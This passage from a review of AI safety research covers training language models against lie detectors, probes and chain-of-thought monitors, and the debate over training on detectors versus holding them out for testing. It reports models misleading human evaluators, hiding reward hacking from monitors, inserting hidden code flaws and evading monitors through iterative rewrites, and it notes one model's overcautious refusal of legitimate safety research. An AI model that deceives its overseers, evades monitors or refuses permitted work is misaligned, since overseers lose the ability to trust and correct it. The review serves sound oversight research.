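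They also tested two compromises, multiplying the probe's score by the verifier's and letting the probe choose which responses to train on. Neither caused a collapse, and the gains of 2.8 and 1.5 points were not statistically significant. Both compromises and the baseline still need an exact verifier to supply the reward, and developers rarely have one for honesty. The project covers one task and one training run from each starting point, so it shows that a collapse can happen but provides little evidence of how often.

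### Toxicity, and whether probes still work afterwards

Wehner and Fritz compared two ways of training Gemma-3-1B against toxicity probes. In one, they used the probes to rank responses from the original model, then trained on those rankings with DPO. In the other, they fine-tuned the model on toxic comments and added the probe's score to the loss, computing that score from the policy's own activations.

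A separate text classifier measured toxicity in responses to 100 test prompts. The original model gave toxic responses to 22–23% of them. "Held-out" probes played no part in training, and "retrained" probes learned from the finished model's activations:

| Training | Toxic responses | AUROC of held-out probes | AUROC of retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
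| DPO with one probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO with ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no probe | 38% | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe in the loss | 35% | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten probes in the loss | 35% | 0.943 | 0.957 |

DPO with probes appeared to reduce toxicity without making the probes useless. Even the probes that had ranked the training pairs kept an AUROC of 0.977 or higher. Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO preserves the features a probe uses because the policy needs them to distinguish chosen from rejected responses. But DPO gives the policy only text and labels, whether the labels come from a probe or a classifier, so this doesn't explain why the classifier version did worse.

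The differences may be mostly noise. Each result comes from one training run, and with 100 prompts per model, the drop from 23% to 14% has a margin of error of about 11 points if we treat the samples as independent. The text classifier used to evaluate the models also labelled the probes' training data and supplied the preferences for the first row, so it is not an independent measure.

Putting the probe in the loss had little effect on behaviour. It reduced toxic responses by three in 100, and in a separate test, raising the penalty's weight from 1 to 1,000 brought no consistent improvement. The probe used in the loss had an AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.974 after fine-tuning without a penalty. Wehner and Fritz think training lowered the scores of both toxic and harmless responses but mostly preserved their order. If so, a developer who kept the old threshold would miss more toxic responses,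 but could recover much of the lost accuracy by choosing a new one.

### A judge that knows the facts

Instead of a probe, the reward can come from a language model that reads the conversation and compares it with the truth. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, used this approach on a simulated house sale. The policy plays a seller who wants a buyer to visit a house with five known features. Another language model estimates what the buyer believes about each feature, and the score measures whether the conversation moved those beliefs away from the truth:

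belief misalignment = (distance from truth after − distance before) / number of seller's messages

Suppose the buyer starts with a belief of 50% on each of five yes-or-no features, a total distance of 2.5, and believes whatever the seller claims. If the seller sends five messages and tells the truth about every feature, the distance falls to 0 and the score is −0.5. Leaving out one feature gives −0.4, and lying about it instead gives −0.3. The score therefore penalises omissions half as much as lies.

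Abdulhai and colleagues used PPO, another on-policy algorithm, to train Llama-3.1-8B to lower this score, which ranges from 0 to 1. The trained model scored 0.11. The paper's headline reduction of 77.6% is relative to Meta's instruction-tuned version, which scored 0.49. But training started from the version without instruction tuning, which scored 0.42, so it reduced misalignment by about 74%. Asking for honesty was not a reliable alternative, since a 70-billion-parameter Llama told to be truthful scored 0.75.

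The seller's task reward also fell from 0.52 to 0.40. Honesty may not be the cause, because a model trained with a different algorithm on the task reward alone also ended at 0.40. Supervised fine-tuning on filtered dialogues kept the task reward at 0.52 and lowered misalignment to 0.25.

The score that fell is the one that training rewarded, so the experiment has no separate measure of success. Across 60 dialogues, the score's correlation with human ratings of deception was 0.788, higher than that of the four other metrics the team tried. That correlation could weaken once a policy has trained to lower the score. Hollinsworth and colleagues also point out that, unlike their own setting, this method assumes the true facts are available for every conversation. A developer who has those facts needs a lie detector much less.

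### People as fallible detectors

Human evaluators, like probes, can miss false answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training on human feedback makes false answers harder for people to catch. Models either answered a question about a long story and argued for their answer, or wrote a program. People did not score responses during training. The reward for the reading task came from one of two models of human judgement, and a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests. Afterwards, 35 readers and 10 programmers judged responses from before and after training, with three minutes per answer and ten per program.

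On questions that the model got wrong both times, evaluators accepted many more of the answers after training:

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The TPR in the first row fell from 59% to 35%, while the share of correct answers barely changed. This TPR counts an answer as flagged whenever an evaluator did not accept it. The trained models made up more convincing evidence and wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. A probe-based method that had worked almost perfectly on a model with deliberately planted flaws did little better than chance on these models. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their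 remaining errors misled people far less.

In the ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later described serious problems in the code for this experiment. In the reading task, the reward model was never given the story, so it could not check whether an answer was right. The policy was given only the opening, which in about 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. In those cases, arguing persuasively was almost the only way for the policy to earn more reward.

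Chandna and colleagues repeated the version with general chat preferences, this time with a newer model, step-by-step reasoning and full rather than shortened stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and it no longer fell as the reward rose. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but still did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the original model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but not why its accuracy fell as the reward rose.

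Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information by design, since human judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues object that those judges had other help and that the original paper never mentions the restriction. They also found that about a third of the programming prompts were cut short, but they did not retrain the programming model or repeat the tests with people. The rise in accepted errors is still evidence that a policy can learn to mislead people when it has little chance of being right, but it is weak evidence that this happens in well-designed training.

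### Why the results differ

These experiments differ in what the detector reads, how hard training optimises against it and who checks the result:

| Study | What supplies the score | Optimisation | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papadatos and Freedman | Probe on a fixed reward model | Best of up to 32 | GPT-4 |
| Prasad and colleagues | Probes on the original model | 360 steps of reinforcement learning | Gemini, which also labelled the probes' data |
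| Wehner and Fritz, DPO | Probes on the original model | Fixed pairs | Classifier that also labelled the probes' data |
| Wehner and Fritz, fine-tuning | Probes on the policy itself | Loss computed through the probe | The same classifier |
| Yeung and Ramaswamy | Probe on a copy of the policy, updated each round | 100 steps of reinforcement learning | Exact verifier |
| Abdulhai and colleagues | Language model with the true facts | PPO | The same score as the reward |
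| Wen and colleagues | Models of human judgement, or two tests | PPO | Answer key and human evaluators |

The Countdown policies exploited wording, so a permanently frozen copy would probably not have prevented their collapse. Goodfire's probes had the narrower task of judging one retraction or correction at a time. The other two scores also limited what a policy could gain from style alone.

The Countdown project gives the clearest evidence on the effect of optimisation, because the same probe helped when used to choose among 16 finished responses but caused a collapse when used as the reward. The number of training steps is a poor guide to whether a collapse will occur, since this one took 100 steps and Goodfire's policy showed no sign of one after 360. The Countdown runs used a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.001). Hollinsworth and colleagues, reviewing related work, note that models have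 also evaded deception probes in the training loop, and that enough KL regularisation or a heavy enough penalty prevents this.

A policy's incentive to exploit the detector also depends on whether the rest of the reward favours the unwanted behaviour. Goodfire's reward gave false claims no advantage over true ones, whereas SOLiD rewards an undetected lie twice as much as the truth. If labellers reward persuasive lies, a policy also trained on a lie detector's score would have a stronger incentive to exploit the detector's errors.

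The most favourable results also tend to come from the less independent measures. Abdulhai and colleagues measured success with the reward itself, and Goodfire used the model that had labelled its probes' training data. These evaluations were less able to reveal a failure, though that doesn't mean the policies were failing. Yeung and Ramaswamy's model had a probe score of 0.99, but its first answer was right 24% of the time. Without the exact verifier, they would have seen only the probe score.

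## The argument over training on a detector or only testing with it

Training with the Countdown probe as the reward ruined accuracy, even though using the probe to choose among finished answers had raised it. In the March 2025 Alignment Forum post on validating against a misalignment detector, Matt MacDermott had argued that developers should expect this difference. A misaligned model is one that does not do what its developers intend, such as one that lies to its users. MacDermott recommends testing models with a misalignment detector but never training on it.

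### MacDermott's example

MacDermott imagines a developer with a list of ideas for training an aligned model, of which only 10% work. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. Trying 100 ideas would give these results on average:

| | Models | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Misaligned | 90 | 9 | 81 |

Suppose the developer tries ideas at random, training and testing a model for each, until one passes. That model has a 50% chance of being aligned, since 9 of the 18 passing models are. Because 18% of models pass, this takes 1/0.18, or about 5.6, attempts on average.

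The alternative is to add a penalty for failing the test to the training loss. MacDermott assumes the test is easy to evade, so that a small change to the weights of a misaligned model that fails would make it pass. Training would probably find that change. All 100 models would then pass but only 10 would be aligned, so the developer would learn nothing from a pass. He admits that this 10% is a judgement about how training would go, whereas the 50% follows from Bayes' rule.

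### Why discarding models differs from changing them

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply here in odds:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)

Before the test, the odds that a model is aligned are 1 to 9. Aligned models pass 90% of the time and misaligned models 10%, a ratio of 9, so the odds after a pass are even. Discarding models that fail doesn't change this ratio, because the result affects only whether the developer keeps the model. Training uses the result to change the model, which can raise the pass rate of misaligned models from 10% to nearly 100% and lower the ratio to about 1.

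MacDermott illustrates this with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence, and the first to manage it probably speaks French. Bob uses the same test but announces the prize and the sentence on a poster, so passers-by who don't speak French look up the translation.

An experiment in Anthropic's 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview gives a rough idea of how much repeated feedback helps a model evade a monitor. The monitor reads training transcripts and looks for reward hacks, which are ways to earn the reward without doing the task properly. Researchers took hacks that the monitor reliably caught and had the model rewrite the transcripts to make the hacks harder to detect. After a single attempt, the monitor still flagged every hack often enough to count as a severe issue. When the model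 could make up to 50 edits over ten rounds and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below that level. The experiment did not change the model's weights, so it tests search with feedback rather than training.

### Filtering single responses

A developer can apply the same method to responses. Suppose a model lies in 20% of its responses to every prompt, and a detector has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. Of 1,000 responses, 200 are lies, and the detector misses 20 of them. It passes 792 of the 800 truthful responses. If the developer discards everything flagged, lies make up 20 of the remaining 812 responses, or about 2.5%.

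Training can in theory reach the same result. If the reward only penalises flagged responses, and a KL penalty keeps the policy close to the original model, a heavier penalty on flags brings the ideal policy closer to the filtered distribution, where flagged responses are gone and the rest keep their relative proportions, so lies again make up 2.5%. This changes when something else in the reward favours missed lies. Under SOLiD's payoffs, the ideal policy at the same TPR and a β of 0.1 lies almost all the time. Filtering finished responses doesn't give the model an incentive to produce lies that the detector misses.

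Filtering has a weakness if the lies are concentrated on certain prompts. Suppose the model always lies on 20% of prompts and never on the others. A developer who resamples until a response passes will eventually accept a lie on each of those prompts, after ten attempts on average if the detector's misses are independent. The final share of lies is 20%, the same as with no detector. Allowing at most eight attempts per prompt lowers the share to about 12%, and allowing only one lowers it to 2.5%. So when responses to a prompt keep failing, the developer should leave the prompt unanswered or send it to a person.

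### Objections to the example

A commenter on MacDermott's post raised the equivalent problem for models. The example treats training ideas as independent, but alignment may be easy, so that many ideas work, or hard, so that almost none do. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. A model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But each failure is evidence that no idea works, so a model that first passes on the second attempt has a 10% chance, and one that first passes on the third has about a 1% chance. A developer who keeps trying ideas until a model passes gets an aligned model 10% of the time, the same as without a test. MacDermott replied that some ideas would fail even if alignment were easy, so testing would still help.

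The test is also much less useful when aligned models are rare. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance of alignment from 1% to 2%. MacDermott accepts this. His post disputes a narrower claim, that a developer who detects misalignment can only stop developing AI or train against the detector. Combining several weak tests would give stronger evidence if their errors were independent, but a model would have to pass seven tests of this strength to raise the chance from 1% to just over half.

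Real developers also look at which models did well, adjust the training and try again, usually aiming for the highest possible score and not just a pass. MacDermott concedes that this is a better search than random resampling and that developers can overfit to a test this way, but he says it causes far fewer problems in practice than training on the test directly.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist is less reassured. Discussing a system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model, nostalgebraist describes a developer running the same evaluations on many snapshots of a model and using the results to guide further training. If the developer continues until the model passes most of the evaluations, the released model is bound to pass most of them, so its results are no longer clear evidence of alignment.

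*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* compares a similar cycle to natural selection. Training for ability produces some bad behaviours, the developer removes those the detectors catch, and further training produces more. Over many rounds, the behaviours that survive are the ones the detectors miss. The post proposes evaluating the last version of the model before any training on the detectors, and trusting the newer version no more than that one.

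### The case for training on some tests

A reply to MacDermott on the same forum accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion that a developer should always hold the test back. Training on a test may make it less informative, but it may also produce more aligned models. Both effects enter the odds formula, so a gain in one can offset a loss in the other. The first two rows below are MacDermott's cases, and the others use invented numbers:

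| Use of the test | Models aligned before testing | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Passing models that are aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing only | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| Training, no benefit | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| Training, some benefit | 30% | 3 | 56% |
| Training, large benefit | 60% | 1 | 60% |

In the last row, the test no longer works, yet the developer is better off than with testing only. The reply suggests that such gains are most likely early in training. A weak model may be unable to fake a good result, and if its values tend to persist once formed, rewarding good behaviour at that stage could shape them. A more capable model might respond to the same reward by learning to fake a good result.

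Cost also limits how many runs a developer can discard. A developer who can afford three training runs has only a 45% chance of getting at least one that passes MacDermott's test. The reply gives a hypothetical case in which each run costs $10 billion and an organisation might discard several before abandoning the approach. It suggests using good tests on disposable runs to find out which training ideas are bad. This makes better use of the results than resampling, but it is also a form of the feedback that worries nostalgebraist, so the developer would need another test for the final model.

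The reply also disputes that an easily evaded test must lead to evasion. The effect of a small penalty depends on what the rest of the loss rewards. If the loss already strongly favours honest behaviour, or strongly favours misbehaviour that the test can detect, the penalty may change little. Evasion is most likely when the loss rewards detectable and undetectable misbehaviour almost equally. SOLiD's payoffs give a stronger incentive to evade, because they reward missed lies more than detected ones.

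### The 2026 debate over model internals

Zvi Mowshowitz named the strict position in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). He holds that developers should train on a model's final output but never on the techniques they use to work out what the model is doing, such as reading its activations or its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering). Training on these techniques, he argues, teaches the model to defeat them. Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a more measured claim in 2022, that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts produces partly more aligned thoughts and partly unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect.

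*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) describes how OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks with a monitor that penalised signs of reward hacking in the model's chain of thought. The model learned to keep cheating without revealing it there. But the monitor couldn't see the model's actions, and a commenter, Josh Levy, argued that this made hiding the intention the easiest way to avoid the penalty. If the monitor had also read the code, solving the problem honestly might have been easier.

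The dispute revived in February 2026, when critics objected to Goodfire's work on using probes in training. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, defended research in this area in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), without endorsing the use of such methods on the most advanced models. He argues that some things developers care about are hard to specify from behaviour alone, such as whether a model acted well only because it knew someone was watching. All training optimises some imperfect measure of good behaviour, and he sees no fundamental reason to accept measures based on output but forbid those based on activations. Whether he is right depends on facts that researchers have not yet established.

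He also questions how much developers would lose by training on internals. The main argument against doing so is that they need internals for a final test, but he does not trust any existing lie detector enough to use it as that test.

Nanda expects the risk to vary with the method. The probe has to be very robust if a model can only do well at its task by defeating it. If the model can also do well by behaving as intended, evading the probe only has to be harder than behaving as intended. Goodfire's policy was in the second situation, since nothing in its reward favoured false claims.

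Nanda is more worried about probes that developers keep retraining, for example every 100 steps. A new probe may still be able to read a policy that evades a fixed one, but repeated retraining rewards the policy for becoming hard for any probe to read. One commenter objected that if a model has so far shifted its activations in ways a new linear probe can follow, it might continue to do so. Nanda replied that continued training puts much more pressure on the model to become hard to probe.

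Commenters also disagreed about whether using the probe's output as a reward is safer than training on a loss computed through the probe. Nanda is less concerned about a reward, because it gives the model no gradient for learning how to break the probe. Another commenter guessed that a reward is riskier, because reinforcement learning would teach evasion that works on many probes, while a gradient would mostly defeat one particular probe. Neither offered experimental evidence for this comparison.

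Others think the danger depends on how closely a probe tracks the cause of the behaviour. If a probe relies on a feature that merely accompanies lying, a policy can easily drop the feature and keep lying. But if the policy needs the feature in order to lie, hiding it from the probe would also interfere with the lie. On this view, anyone who trains on a probe should first explain why the feature would be harder to change than the misbehaviour. The Countdown probe would have failed that requirement, since the policy could produce the style of a correct solution without solving the puzzle. Detectors that flag denials or the instruction to lie, rather than lying itself, would also fail it.

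### Keeping a detector in reserve

The strongest reply to Nanda came from Bronson Schoen, who argued that developers need a detector that played no part in training. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the chain of thought, and one who has also trained on the chain of thought can still check the activations. Once the developer trains on the activations too, nothing is left to check, so an absence of bad signs may only mean that the model has learned to hide them. Schoen also expects companies to adopt any useful technique unless someone has shown that it causes hiding, which he considers the wrong burden of proof.

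Nanda answered that many detectors can be built from a model's activations. If linear probes stop working, non-linear ones may still work, and a probe for one concept may still work after training against a probe for another. On this view, losing one detector to training is acceptable, but training on every reliable detector would be a serious mistake because none would be left for testing.

How much protection a reserve detector gives depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the one used in training. Suppose two detectors each catch 90% of a test set of 1,000 lies, and the developer trains on detector A and keeps detector B in reserve. If the policy learns to tell only the kinds of lie that A missed, B's usefulness depends on how many of those 100 lies it catches:

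| Lies missed by both detectors | B's TPR on all 1,000 lies | B's TPR on the lies A missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (independent errors) | 90% | 90% |
| 60 | 90% | 40% |
| 100 (identical errors) | 90% | 0% |

The usual accuracy figure is the same in every row, so a developer should measure the reserve detector on lies that got past the training detector. Even that may overstate how well the reserve detector works, because a policy can discover kinds of lie that are not in the test set. A commenter on *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggested a more direct test: train a model against one of several detection methods and measure how much worse the others become at catching the misbehaviour that remains.

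Existing results are mixed. Wehner and Fritz's held-out toxicity probes still worked after training, but they were the same type as the probes used in training. *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a study by researchers at FAR.AI, found that a held-out probe can fail even when no detector is used in training. In one experiment, models could see the test that would score their program, and the reward favoured copying the expected answer into the code. Probes trained on other kinds of deception initially separated this cheating from honest solutions with an AUROC of about 0.99. After ordinary reinforcement learning, their AUROC fell to between 0.38 and 0.66, and probes refitted to the trained model on the same kinds of deception did no better.

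A new probe trained on examples of the cheating detected it perfectly, so the information was still in the activations. The models had also become more willing to call such cheating acceptable, so they may no longer have represented it as deception. A developer would have needed labelled examples of the new behaviour to train the new probe. For lies, careful labellers would have to provide those examples.

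Some researchers would rather train on several different detectors at once, hoping that honesty becomes easier than evading all of them. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 learned to insert hidden flaws into code. With only a monitor of the finished code, the model used its reasoning to plan subtler flaws, and with only a monitor of the reasoning and code, it argued in its reasoning that the flaws were harmless. When Anthropic trained against both monitors, the model could not use its reasoning to insert flaws more successfully without triggering the reasoning monitor. The post tentatively concludes that developers should train on some detectors, perhaps many, and keep others for evaluation. But a setup that works against one model may fail against a more capable one, and each detector added to training leaves one fewer for evaluation.

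### Anthropic's stated practice

Anthropic states in its report on Mythos Preview that it does not train directly against its training monitors, its alignment audits or its monitoring of deployed models. It also does not train against monitoring of chains of thought or activations, with two exceptions. Filters that could read chains of thought selected some of the data for supervised fine-tuning, and in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, a technical error exposed chains of thought to the code that calculated rewards.

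The monitors influence training indirectly. When one reveals a problem, Anthropic builds a simple evaluation that reproduces it and uses that evaluation to compare fixes. The training data for the fix comes from a third source that differs from both the evaluation and the original monitoring. This follows the usual division in machine learning between training, validation and test data, with the monitors and audits as the test set. In one case, the model refused legitimate requests for safety research. Anthropic traced this to an imbalance in other safety data and corrected it without training on any safety research requests.

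The policy has proved hard to carry out. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), gives the share of affected episodes as 5.1% for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for its successors Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic acknowledges in the report that it found more of these leaks after believing it had removed almost all of them. Redwood Research warns in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* that a developer can easily put training pressure on something it meant to hold out, and that evaluations can then be badly misleading.

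Anthropic still considers it unlikely that training has overfitted its models to its alignment assessment, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a summary of the August report. Mowshowitz is more doubtful, because developers who know what they will measure tend to make choices that improve the result, even if they never train on the measurement.
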